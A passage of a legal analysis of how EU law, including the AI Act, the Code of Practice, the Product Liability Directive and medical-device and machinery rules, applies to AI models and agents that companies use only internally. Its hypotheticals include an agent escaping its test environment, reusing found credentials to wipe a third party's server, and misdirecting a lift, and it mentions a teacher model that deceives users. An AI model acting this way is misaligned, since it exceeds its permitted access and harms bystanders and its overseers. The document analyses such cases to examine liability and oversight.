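The heavy duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Parliament announcement reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, lists the areas covered as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Software development and AI research are not among them, so the Dublin agent is not high-risk, however capable it is.

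The agent could become high-risk if the company gave it another job. Annex III covers recruitment and the evaluation of workers, so using the agent to rank applicants or rate engineers would make it high-risk. Annex III also covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which might include a data centre. But under the 2026 amendments, a system used solely for automation or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that starts training runs is therefore probably not a safety component, but one that controls a data centre's fire protection might be.

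An internal hiring tool is the clearest high-risk case. On the own-use view, a company that builds one for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer. As the provider, it must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and carry out a conformity assessment, which it can do itself for this kind of tool. As the deployer, it must tell applicants that it uses the tool. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, as long as the company documents its reasons before putting the system into service. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that ranks applicants normally does so.

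These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I.

A system already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The own-use view can therefore sometimes help a company. If its recruiters start using a tool in November 2027 and it sells identical copies in 2028, it can argue that the copies are exempt too. Recital 39 of the amending regulation supports this argument because it bases the exemption on the date the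 first unit was placed on the market or put into service. But a company that made this argument for its hiring tool would find it hard to deny that its research agent was also in service.

For the research agent, the remaining duties are light. Article 5 bans certain practices whatever the system's risk category, including inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break this ban without intending to produce such material if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it.

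The ban doesn't affect an agent that only writes code, but it could cover an internal image generator that complies with any request. According to the European Parliament and Council, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability, and possible safeguards include usage restrictions and abuse detection. A company could probably keep the generator in service by limiting access and monitoring what staff produce with it.

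The AI literacy duty also applies to the research agent, but Parliament and the Council weakened it in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. A company with many AI engineers would have little trouble complying.

The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it is to the Dublin engineers. It must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. An authority could treat computer code as text here, since the Commission does so when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The July amendments give providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output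 of systems "placed on the market" before August. Read literally, this gives no extra time for a system that the company had only put into service internally.

The supervisory powers are much stronger than these duties. Because the company built both the agent and the model, Article 75 makes the AI Office responsible for supervising the agent. The new Article 75a allows AI Office officials to enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to give them access to a system or to keep relevant data. A company that resists can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office can use some of these powers before it opens a formal investigation, including after a complaint. Treating the agent as a system in service could therefore allow officials to enter the Dublin office, even if the company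 had almost no duties specific to the agent.

### The model as a source of systemic risk

The duties attached to a model depend mainly on its capabilities, usually measured by training compute, rather than on the task engineers give it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes that threshold or the provider learns that it will.

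Notification can therefore come long before release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers should estimate the total computing power before they start a large training run, because they have to plan and reserve it in advance. A provider that expects to pass the threshold must send its estimate, to two significant figures, and explain its method. Providers that expect to stay below the threshold must keep checking, because later training counts towards the total.

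It is unclear whether a company must notify the European Commission of a model that it doesn't plan to release. The Commission's service desk describes the duty as applying when providers "know they are developing one of the most advanced models", which would include unreleased models. But the Commission's FAQ refers to notification of models "to be placed on the EU market". The FAQ's wording fits the Act better, because a developer becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. Whether the duty covers an unreleased model therefore depends on the disputed reading of Recital 97.

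If the company had to notify, it could still argue under Article 52(2) that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", and a model used only inside the company has no obvious value chain. But under the Commission's guidelines, the company cannot base this argument on measures it has taken or plans to take to reduce the risk. Keeping a model in-house looks like such a measure, since the company could reverse it at any time. The company would also have to support its argument with evidence, and its duties would continue while the Commission considers the argument.

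Article 55 contains the main safety duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), SpringLex's online copy of the provision, includes risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, so the duty extends beyond what customers might do with it. For the model in the example, a serious assessment would have to consider the agent's access to code and the computing cluster, because testing the model only in a chat window would reveal little about what it could do with that access.

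The provider must also record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. If the agent escaped from its test environment and seriously damaged another company's systems, the provider would have to report this without waiting for the victim to complain. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission lists theft among the dangers, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover that risk for internal models.

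The ordinary duties on general-purpose models fit an internal model less well. Article 53 requires documentation for companies that build the model into their own products, but an internal model has no such customers. It also requires the provider to publish a summary of the training content of every model it places on the market. If internal use counted as placing on the market, the company would have to publish this summary even for a model whose existence it might have kept secret. This poor fit suggests that lawmakers mainly had released models in mind. It is weaker evidence that they meant to exclude internal ones, because a duty to inform customers can have no effect when there are none, and the duties in Article 55 work just as well without customers.

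### Internal use in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice deals with internal use more directly than the Act does. The Code's glossary defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so a signatory's own use counts. In the passages that Pistillo quotes, signatories promise to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, and to continue developing, supplying or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A signatory that judged a covered model's risks unacceptable would therefore have to stop using it internally as well as delay its release.

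The Code also treats the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. This fits Recital 110 of the Act, which mentions risks from models that train other models. Pistillo points out that if the Act covers internal models, signatories must evaluate them for this capability. Some companies already run such evaluations on models they release, but the models that do AI research inside a company may be different.

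Signatories submit their findings to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. An unreleased research agent could therefore appear in the report on a released model if the company plans to use the agent to improve that model. The company only has to give a high-level description, however, so the report might reveal that the agent exists but not what it can do.

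The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show the Commission that they meet the same legal duties in another way. The Commission's service desk reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. But the Code can't extend the Act to models that the Act doesn't cover. A company could sign the Code, follow it for every product and still consider a separate internal model not covered by the Code.

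### Duties before release

Pistillo distinguishes whether the Act covers models that stay internal from what a provider must do before releasing a covered model. The two are easy to confuse because both concern work inside the company. A provider that plans to release a model can have duties during months of internal use beforehand, regardless of whether the Act covers own use.

These duties depend on what counts as the model's lifecycle, because under Recital 114 providers of models with systemic risk should take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". According to the European Commission's guidelines, the lifecycle doesn't include smaller experimental runs before the large pre-training run. Once the large run begins, the provider should assess and reduce systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines don't list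 examples of key decisions, but letting hundreds of engineers connect the model to the company's code would be a natural one.

Suppose the company begins pre-training in January, gives the model to its engineers in June and plans to sell it in December. Under the Commission's approach, the company notifies the Commission around January, if the estimated training compute is high enough, and assesses the risks during training and before the June rollout. By December, its assessments cover six months of internal use. If it had first assessed the model in November, it would have missed the months when its staff relied on the model most heavily without outside scrutiny.

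The company can object to this timetable because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer isn't yet a provider at that stage. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, and that notification before the end of training would make little sense if no duty could apply before release.

One way to reconcile these provisions is to follow ordinary product law, under which a maker's preparatory work is judged only when the product enters the market. The company would have to be able to show in December that it had assessed the model properly since January. On this reading, the law influences the company's behaviour before release, but the Commission may have to wait until release to penalise a failure.

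If the company cancels the release in November and keeps the model for its own staff, it never becomes a provider by selling the model. The duties it was preparing to meet may then no longer apply, though its engineers may go on using the model exactly as before. The Commission could then rely only on Recital 97 and its own internal-processes example. A company could also avoid deciding whether to release a model, since no rule sets a deadline.

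### When an internal successor is a new model

Once one version of a model is on the market, its provider has lifecycle duties for every other version from the same large pre-training run, including any that someone else develops on its behalf.

The original provider's internal version can remain the same model however much further training it receives. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the test based on computing power applies only to other companies that modify a model. Such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

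| Internal model | Origin | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Version that complies with any request | Same pre-training run as the released model | Same model |
| Much more capable research version | Extensive further training of the released model by its provider | Same model |
| Next generation | New large pre-training run | New model |
| Large "teacher" that generates training material for a smaller product | Separate pre-training runs for teacher and product | Probably two models |
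| Combination of two models' parameters | Two pre-training runs | Unclear |

The broad definition prevents a company from avoiding these duties by selling a weak version of a model, training a much stronger one from it for internal use and claiming that the stronger one is an unrelated research project. The internal version may be the more important one to assess, because the company may have removed its safeguards or given it more tools. If the internal version has materially new capabilities, a signatory of the Code should update its report on the model, even if customers still have the old version.

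The definition can also delay duties. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a company keeps improving such a model internally, it can argue that the latest version is still the same model and therefore also has until 2027. This argument follows from the Commission's approach, but the result would be strange if the internal version were among the most capable models in the world.

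The test is less convincing for models that share methods or training material but not a pre-training run. If engineers started a new run with the same design and nearly the same data as the released model, the result would be a new model under the guidelines. Distillation, in which developers train one model (the pupil) on the outputs of another (the teacher), raises a similar problem. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, but doesn't explain how to classify a teacher and its pupil when each had its own pre-training run.

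If the teacher and the pupil are separate models, the company could sell the pupil and keep the more capable teacher for its own staff. The pupil's risk assessment covers its development, so the company would still have to consider what the teacher contributed, which might include a hidden tendency to deceive users. But that assessment would not normally cover whether the teacher could attack the company's own network.

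The lifecycle duties therefore leave out only some internally deployed models, mainly those that come from their own large pre-training run and have no version on the EU market or on the way there. They include models whose release the company has cancelled. There may be few such models, since a company that pays for a large training run usually wants to sell something made from it. But one of them could be a company's most capable model, and for that model the duties in Articles 52 and 55 still depend on whether internal use counts as placing it on the market.

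### The Commission's powers and what it can find out

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request can by itself lead to a fine.

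The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported just before the powers took effect. That sanction works poorly against a model that nobody outside the company can buy. An order to reduce the risk, for example by cutting the agent's access to the computing cluster, would matter more. The company would comply sooner if it also had products on the EU market and turnover at stake.

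The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the AI Office sent them to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses that the requests are not findings that anyone has broken the law. They could still be relevant to internal models. A company is likely to keep released and unreleased models on the same infrastructure, so its answers about how it protects released models may reveal something about how it protects unreleased ones.

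A request about a model that the company has never released would be harder to justify. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* covers requests to the provider of a general-purpose model, and a developer is a provider only of models it has placed on the market. A request must also state its legal basis and purpose, according to the European Commission's service desk page *Article 91*. This is the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which an authority needs information to establish that it may request that information.

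This circular problem is easier to solve if the company sells other models. The Commission could ask which of the company's pre-training runs exceeded the threshold and which products came from each. It would have good reason to ask, because it can't otherwise tell whether an internal model is a version of one on the market, or whether the company has failed to notify it of a model that it meant to sell. The company might object that a list of all its runs goes beyond what the Commission needs to check the models on sale. The company would have a stronger case for withholding the details of a run that led to no product than for refusing to say whether the run took place.

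The Commission also learns about models without formal requests. It says that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission regards these dialogues as its first tool for checking compliance. They can cover future plans that would never appear in a published document, but they depend on what the company chooses to bring up. Model Reports have the same weakness for models that a company believes are outside the Act.

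Information can also come from people outside the company. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk, and the Commission can then consider designating it as a model with systemic risk. The panel is well placed to notice when a released model is more capable than expected, but it has much less information about a model that has no outside users and about which the company has published nothing.

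If a developer has no model on the EU market, the Commission may find it easier to intervene over the agent than over the model. If the Dublin engineers' work puts the agent into service, the AI Office can act on a complaint about it, which one of the engineers could make, and inspect the Dublin office under Article 75a. If only the staff in California used the agent, there would be no EU office to inspect, and probably no one in Europe would know that the model existed.

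## Liability for harm caused by a product that was never sold

Inspecting the Dublin office would not compensate anyone the agent had already harmed. They would have to sue under the Product Liability Directive or under other national law, such as negligence. Of the four laws, the directive departs most clearly from the market trigger, because it covers a product from its first business use in the EU even if nobody ever sells it. Its definition of a manufacturer also includes a company that makes a product for its own use.

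### How the 2024 directive fixes its starting point

Article 4(1) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* includes software in the definition of a product. Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example and treats software as a product whether people install it, access it through the cloud or subscribe to it as a service. The agent is therefore a product even if the Dublin engineers only open it in a browser, although browser-only access would count against coverage under the Cyber Resilience Act.

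The same recital excludes information and "the mere source code of software". The company could argue that a model's parameters, taken alone, are information. That argument would help little once engineers had built the parameters into the agent, because the directive treats intangible parts as components and makes the manufacturer of the whole product liable for defective components it integrated. The directive has no counterpart to the AI Act's separate triggers for models and systems.

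The directive applies once someone places a product on the market, in the standard sense, or puts it into service. Under Article 4(9), someone puts a product into service by using it for the first time in the EU as part of a commercial activity, paid or free, if nobody has already placed it on the market. The AI Act's definition of putting into service also requires a supply and an intended purpose. Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to show that the company supplied the agent to itself or that such an open-ended agent has an intended purpose.

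In the 2008 template, only someone who markets a product is its manufacturer. Article 4(10)(c) of the directive instead covers anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". Strictly, this clause is unnecessary, because point (a) already covers anyone who develops a product, but lawmakers apparently wanted to leave no doubt. They also wrote in Recital 12 that certain definitions should follow the template, so they are unlikely to have changed the definition of manufacturer by accident.

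A manufacturer escapes liability under Article 11(1)(a) if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The company in the example can easily prove that it never placed the agent on the market, but once its Dublin engineers have used the agent for work, it can no longer prove that it never put the agent into service.

The company's best reply is to argue from the words "commercial activity" that putting into service is limited to products that a business uses to serve other people. Article 4(9) covers use "in return for payment or free of charge", an odd phrase for a tool that only the maker's own staff use. Recital 26 also describes the activities it covers as a "mode of supply", and gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that may enter service without a sale. Even on that reading, the own-use clause would still have some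 effect, since it would cover a hospital that makes a drug for its patients.

The injured person has the better argument, because Article 4(9) requires the use of the product to be in the course of a commercial activity and doesn't mention supply. A company that uses an agent to write software for sale is using the agent in the course of a commercial activity. No court has decided the point, because the directive does not yet apply to any product.

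Calling the agent's work research would not help the company either, because Article 2 has no equivalent of the AI Act's research exclusions. It does exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, and nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. A university group that builds an agent for pure science might fall outside the directive because its work isn't commercial, but a company doing the same research to improve its products would find it hard to argue that its work isn't commercial.

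### The cut-off date and the national laws

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive was to keep applying to products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

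If the Dublin engineers started using the agent in October 2026, the old directive would apply at first. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the cut-off may bring an older product under the new rules. Recital 40 extends this to changes that result from an AI system's continuous learning. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it and it alters the hazard or raises the risk. These are much the same conditions as in the Commission's general guide. A company that retrains its agent every week and keeps giving it new tools will probably meet both conditions before long. Without a risk assessment, it could hardly claim that it foresaw the changes.

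The directive does not apply directly (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Each member state has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) later counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished and predicted that many states would be late. This later count is probably one too low, since Reed Smith gives the Lithuanian act's number and the date parliament adopted it, 25 June.

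Ireland, where the example agent is in use, is one of the seven early-stage states. Mondaq's *Priority Tech Legislation For Irish Government* (2026) reported that the government was still preparing the outline of a bill to align Irish law with EU product liability standards. But Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reported that the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

If Ireland is late in transposing the directive, an injured person can't enforce it directly against a private company. Irish courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the victim might also seek damages from the state for the delay. When Ireland legislates, it can't leave out companies that make products for their own use, because Article 3 bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules unless the directive allows them.

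### The hospital that used its own fluid

Under the 1985 directive, a producer escaped liability if it proved that it had not "put the product into circulation", a phrase the directive did not define. Even under that directive, internal use was not a complete defence, as the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Veedfald* (2001) shows.

In November 1990, Henning Veedfald was about to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark. Staff prepared the kidney by flushing it with a fluid that another hospital's dispensary had made for use at Skejby. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked and the kidney could not be transplanted. The district of Århus, which owned both hospitals, argued that the fluid was for "strictly internal use" and had never left the hospitals' control, and that hospitals running entirely on public money had no economic purpose.

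The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It interpreted the exemption strictly, as meant mainly for cases where someone other than the producer had taken the product out of the manufacturing process. The hospitals' control over the fluid was not decisive, because a patient has to enter a hospital's sphere of control to receive treatment. It also did not matter whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it. The manufacture was still an economic activity even though it was publicly funded.

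A person harmed by an internal AI agent could cite *Veedfald* to argue that a company does not escape liability by making and using a product in-house. But the Court's reasoning is hard to apply to a bystander. The fluid was meant for Veedfald, and he had to enter the hospital to benefit from it. Someone whose files the agent deletes has never entered the company's premises, and the agent was not built to serve them. Under the old wording, the company would have had a reasonable defence. The new wording removes this difficulty because first use in a commercial activity is enough, wherever the victim is. Recital 26 also covers products made for a publicly funded service, which was the hospital's situation.

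Another passage in the judgment helps the company, because the Court accepted that the old directive did not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, such as use before manufacture was complete. If a model caused harm during testing, the company would argue that nobody had yet put it into service. The victim could answer that Article 4(9) requires only a first use, not a finished product or an intended purpose, and that engineers who run a test are using the model as the company intends. Both positions are tenable, so the boundary between testing and use is uncertain here too, although the victim has a stronger argument under the directive's wording than under the AI Act's.

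Recital 49 protects a manufacturer that proves another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. That would help the company if a thief copied and used the model, but it doesn't cover an agent that gets out of its test environment unaided, because no other person caused it to leave.

### The vaccine and the marketing process

*O'Byrne* looks much better for the company. The European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice states, in relation to liability for defective products* (2006), sets out the facts. A British child, Declan O'Byrne, suffered severe injury after a vaccination in November 1992. Eight years later he sued the British company that distributed the vaccine, believing that it was the producer. The producer was its French parent. He sued the parent in October 2002, and it argued that the ten-year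 period for claims had already run out.

The European Court of Justice had to decide whether the ten years began when the parent transferred the vaccine to its subsidiary or when the subsidiary sold it. It held that a product is in circulation once it has left production and entered a marketing process, in the form meant for the public. An AI agent that stays inside a company never enters a marketing process, so it would not be in circulation under this test.

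However, the test was made for the ten-year time limit in Article 11, as the UK Supreme Court said in a later judgment in the same litigation. For that rule, the Court of Justice wanted objective criteria and legal certainty. In *Veedfald*, which concerned an exemption from liability, it had looked to the directive's purpose instead. Under Article 17 of the new directive, the ten years begin when the product is placed on the market or put into service, so even the time limit no longer requires marketing. A company can hardly use *O'Byrne* to restore a condition that lawmakers left out of the new definition.

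The Court's remarks on corporate groups are more likely to remain useful. If a subsidiary is closely tied to the producer, national courts must ask whether it is really involved in manufacturing. If it is, the two may count as one producer, and a transfer between them does not put the product into circulation. Separate legal personality, invoices and ownership of the goods do not decide the question.

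Suppose the Dublin engineers work for an Irish subsidiary. If parent and subsidiary count as one producer, the engineers' first use of the agent is the producer's own use. If they are separate, the parent has supplied the agent to another company and has probably placed it on the market. The parent could again deny that sharing within the group is a commercial supply, and add that the subsidiary alone put the agent into service. The company that built the agent would then escape liability because its subsidiary employs the engineers. *O'Byrne* gives a court good reason to disregard that arrangement.

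### A claim over the Dublin agent

Suppose Ireland has passed its law and the Dublin engineers first use the agent in January 2027. In March an engineer asks it to free storage space. The agent finds old login details in the company's files and uses them to wipe a hosting firm's server, destroying a Dublin woman's only copies of her family photographs. In a worse version, it sends faulty commands to a lift in a neighbouring building and a visitor breaks an arm.

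Both victims can claim compensation under Article 5, which covers "any natural person who suffers damage", so they need not have bought or used the agent, or known that it existed. Damage includes physical injury and the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. The woman would have no material loss if she could restore the photographs from a free backup.

Each victim must still prove the damage, a defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and under Recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour is responsible for the harm it causes. The company can't avoid liability by showing that the agent was safe in January and became dangerous through retraining in February, because Article 11(2) excludes that defence when the defect lies in software within the manufacturer's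 control. An internal agent always remains within its manufacturer's control.

The outcome depends heavily on who suffers the loss and what kind of loss it is, even if the agent makes the same mistake each time.

| Loss caused by the agent in use in Dublin | Claim under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company loses its customer database | No | Only natural persons have a claim |
| A freelancer's laptop, for both work and private use, breaks | Yes | Only property with exclusively professional uses is excluded |
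| The same freelancer loses files that she used for both | No | Any professional use excludes the data |
| The agent copies someone's private messages and deletes nothing | No | A leak is not destruction or corruption of data |

Eversheds Sutherland says the rule on data excludes only data used exclusively for professional purposes. Recital 22 contradicts this, because it excludes data that people use for professional purposes "even if not exclusively so".

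The woman whose photographs were on the hosting firm's server can claim under the directive, but the firm can't claim for the damage to its business. It would have to rely on other national law, which the directive leaves in place and which may require proof of fault. A company can claim under the directive only in someone else's right, for example as an insurer that has compensated an injured person.

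Suppose that only the engineers in California use the agent and the visitor in Dublin still breaks an arm. The company has not sold the agent, and nobody has used it in the Union, so the company can prove both parts of the exemption in Article 11(1)(a) and the claim fails, even though the injury happened in the EU. The visitor could argue that the agent was in use in Dublin when it sent commands to the lift, but a product is normally in use where people operate it. The AI Act can apply to a foreign company because people in the EU use its system's output, but the directive has no such rule. The argument would be stronger if the Californians ran the agent on the company's servers in Ireland.

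The result could change if an engineer in Dublin had used the agent even once in February, because the company would then already have put it into service by March. The exemption depends on whether the company had put the agent into service, not on whether the Dublin use caused the harm. The company might reply that EU product law applies to each unit separately and that the copy running in California was a different product from the one in Dublin. That argument would be hard to maintain if both offices shared one installation.

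A model in California can also lead to liability through a product on sale in Europe. If an unreleased model controls a home heating system that can't perform one of its functions without the model, the directive treats this digital service as a component of the system, provided the service is within the manufacturer's control. Someone injured by the system in Germany could sue its manufacturer, even if nobody in the EU had used the model directly.

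### Why liability does not replace duties before use

Unlike the one-off checks that Kwon and Casper criticise, liability gives the company a reason to be careful after every update, because it may have to pay for harm. The company also knows its agent better than any authority does, and no regulator has to choose a date for an assessment or judge whether a change is large enough to report.

But the directive does not require the company to do anything before harm occurs. Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* contrasts the directive's compensation rules with the preventive rules of the General Product Safety Regulation. A company could run a dangerous agent for a year without testing it or telling anyone, and if the agent caused no harm, the company would owe nothing under the directive.

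Victims of an internal agent may also never learn whom to sue. A defective kettle has its maker's name on the base, but the woman who lost her photographs sees only a server that has stopped working. Article 9 allows a court to order the company to disclose evidence once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, but she must already suspect the company to get that far.

Liability is also harder to establish where no safety rules apply. Under Article 10(2)(b), a court presumes that a product is defective if the victim shows that it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. If the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to an internal agent, the victim can't rely on a breach of it and has to prove the defect another way, such as by using the directive's provisions that help victims in technically complex cases.

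The incentive is weakest for break-ins at other organisations, which are among the most likely harms from an agent with strong hacking skills. Hugging Face, for example, is a company, so it could not have claimed for its own losses under the directive, whatever the status of the model that attacked it.

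## Own-use rules for machinery and hospital-made devices, and what a rule for AI could say

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 covers devices that hospitals make for their own patients, and EU machinery law covers machines that companies build for their own factories. Because these rules apply even though nobody sells the product, they are the closest precedents for a rule on internal AI. If the Danish hospital in *Veedfald* made its own kidney-flushing fluid today, it would probably have to meet EU safety requirements before using the fluid on a patient.

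### Devices that hospitals make for themselves

A hospital might make its own device because no suitable one is on sale, for example when manufacturers sell a hormone test only for adults and the hospital needs to test children. According to the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, devices that a hospital made and used itself did not count as put into service under the EU's earlier directives, so the hospital had no duties under them.

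Article 5(4) of the European Union's 2017 regulation reversed this by stating that devices health institutions make and use themselves "shall be considered as having been put into service". A hospital therefore can't argue, as an AI company can, that it has not supplied anything to itself.

Article 5(5) then removes most of the duties that would follow. The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I, but it needs no CE marking or outside assessment if the hospital meets eight conditions:

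- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under appropriate quality management systems.
- It justifies in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs, or meets them well enough.
- It gives the authority information about the device's use on request, including its reasons for making, modifying and using the device.
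- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device, confirms that it meets the safety requirements and gives reasons for any that it does not fully meet.
- It documents the manufacturing process, design and performance in enough detail for the authority to check them against those requirements.
- It makes sure that every device matches the documentation.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

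National authorities can also inspect the hospital, demand further information and restrict particular types of device. The lighter regime does not cover devices made on an industrial scale, a term the regulation does not define. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), a non-binding text by national authorities, lists production volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process as factors to assess case by case. It adds that analysing many patient samples does not by itself make an in-house test industrial. That approach suits a test kit better than an AI model, because a company can make one model and run thousands of copies of it.

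Under the guidance, software that staff use on site can also be an in-house device, and so can software they use remotely, as long as no other legal entity has access. The exemption does not extend to a medical app that patients use at home. A product for research use only is outside the regulation until the hospital gives it a medical purpose, and then Article 5(5) applies. This boundary between research and use is clearer than the AI Act's, but it works because treating patients is a different activity from research, whereas research may be the everyday use of an AI company's agent.

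Under Article 6(2), a device that has not been placed on the market must still comply with the regulation if someone uses it commercially to diagnose or treat a person in the EU online. A laboratory in Ohio that runs its own diagnostic program for patients in Germany must therefore comply, even if the program stays in Ohio. It can't use the lighter regime, which is open only to health institutions in the EU. An AI rule could likewise cover unreleased models that run services for Europeans. It would not cover a model that only does research, because no one in Europe receives a service from it.

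### How the hospital regime works in practice

Hospitals already use this route for AI. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* describes three AI systems built in a German hospital, each for a different purpose and group of patients. The route spares a hospital the long and costly CE-marking process, but *Recent regulatory developments in EU Medical Device Regulation* points out that a device has limited clinical impact if only one legal entity can use it.

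Limiting the exemption to one legal entity also produces arbitrary results. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, one legal entity can include several hospitals in different places, and one hospital can contain several legal entities. *Core Legal Challenges for Medical 3D Printing in the EU* asks whether a hospital would lose the exemption if an industrial partner printed devices on its premises. If an AI rule copied this condition, the US company in the example would lose the lighter regime just because its Dublin engineers worked for an Irish subsidiary. To avoid this, the rule would have to treat a corporate group as one organisation.

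A Commission proposal that the Council of the EU circulated in December 2025 would loosen the conditions. Hospitals could transfer in-house devices to one another in the interest of patient safety or public health. For diagnostic tests, they would no longer have to show that no equivalent is available on the market. BioMed Alliance (2026), writing on behalf of healthcare professionals, supports less paperwork and safe sharing of in-house devices, provided safety standards are not lowered.

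Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, expect the changes to help hospitals develop and share their own tools, but they see three problems with software. A hospital can easily show that no equivalent product exists by adding or altering a feature. If an equivalent appears, the hospital would have ten years to stop relying on the exemption, so an AI system could stay in routine use for that long without the outside checks that commercial products face. A commercial developer could also supply software for a hospital to put into service under the hospital's name, and so reach patients without a conformity assessment of its own.

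Cobbaert works for Philips, which sells medical devices and has to follow the full procedure, so he has a commercial reason to dislike the exemption. The argument about software is still convincing, and it applies even more strongly to AI companies. A frontier developer builds its newest model to have something its competitors lack, so it could truthfully say that no equivalent is on sale, and the condition would not exclude anyone.

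The reform is still before Parliament and the Council. As of August 2026, according to Freyer and colleagues, a draft report in Parliament's public health committee proposed dropping the public declaration and applying the safety requirements proportionately. Without the declaration, the regulation would require hospitals to give authorities information only on request. According to the group's guidance, some countries may require a hospital to notify its authority when it starts using a device, but the EU regulation does not.

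### Machinery that a company builds for itself

EU machinery law is stricter. Directive 2006/42/EC counts a company as a manufacturer if it makes machinery for its own use, and defines putting into service as the first use of machinery in the EU for its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention supply, so the question of whether a company can supply something to itself doesn't arise. Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, keeps own use in the definition of a manufacturer.

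A car-parts company that builds a press for its own production line therefore has the same duties as a company that sells presses. Before workers start using the press, the company must write instructions and complete the usual procedure, from the risk assessment to the CE marking. For some dangerous types of machine, this procedure involves an outside body. The duties are the same because the press can crush a worker's hand whether the employer bought it or built it.

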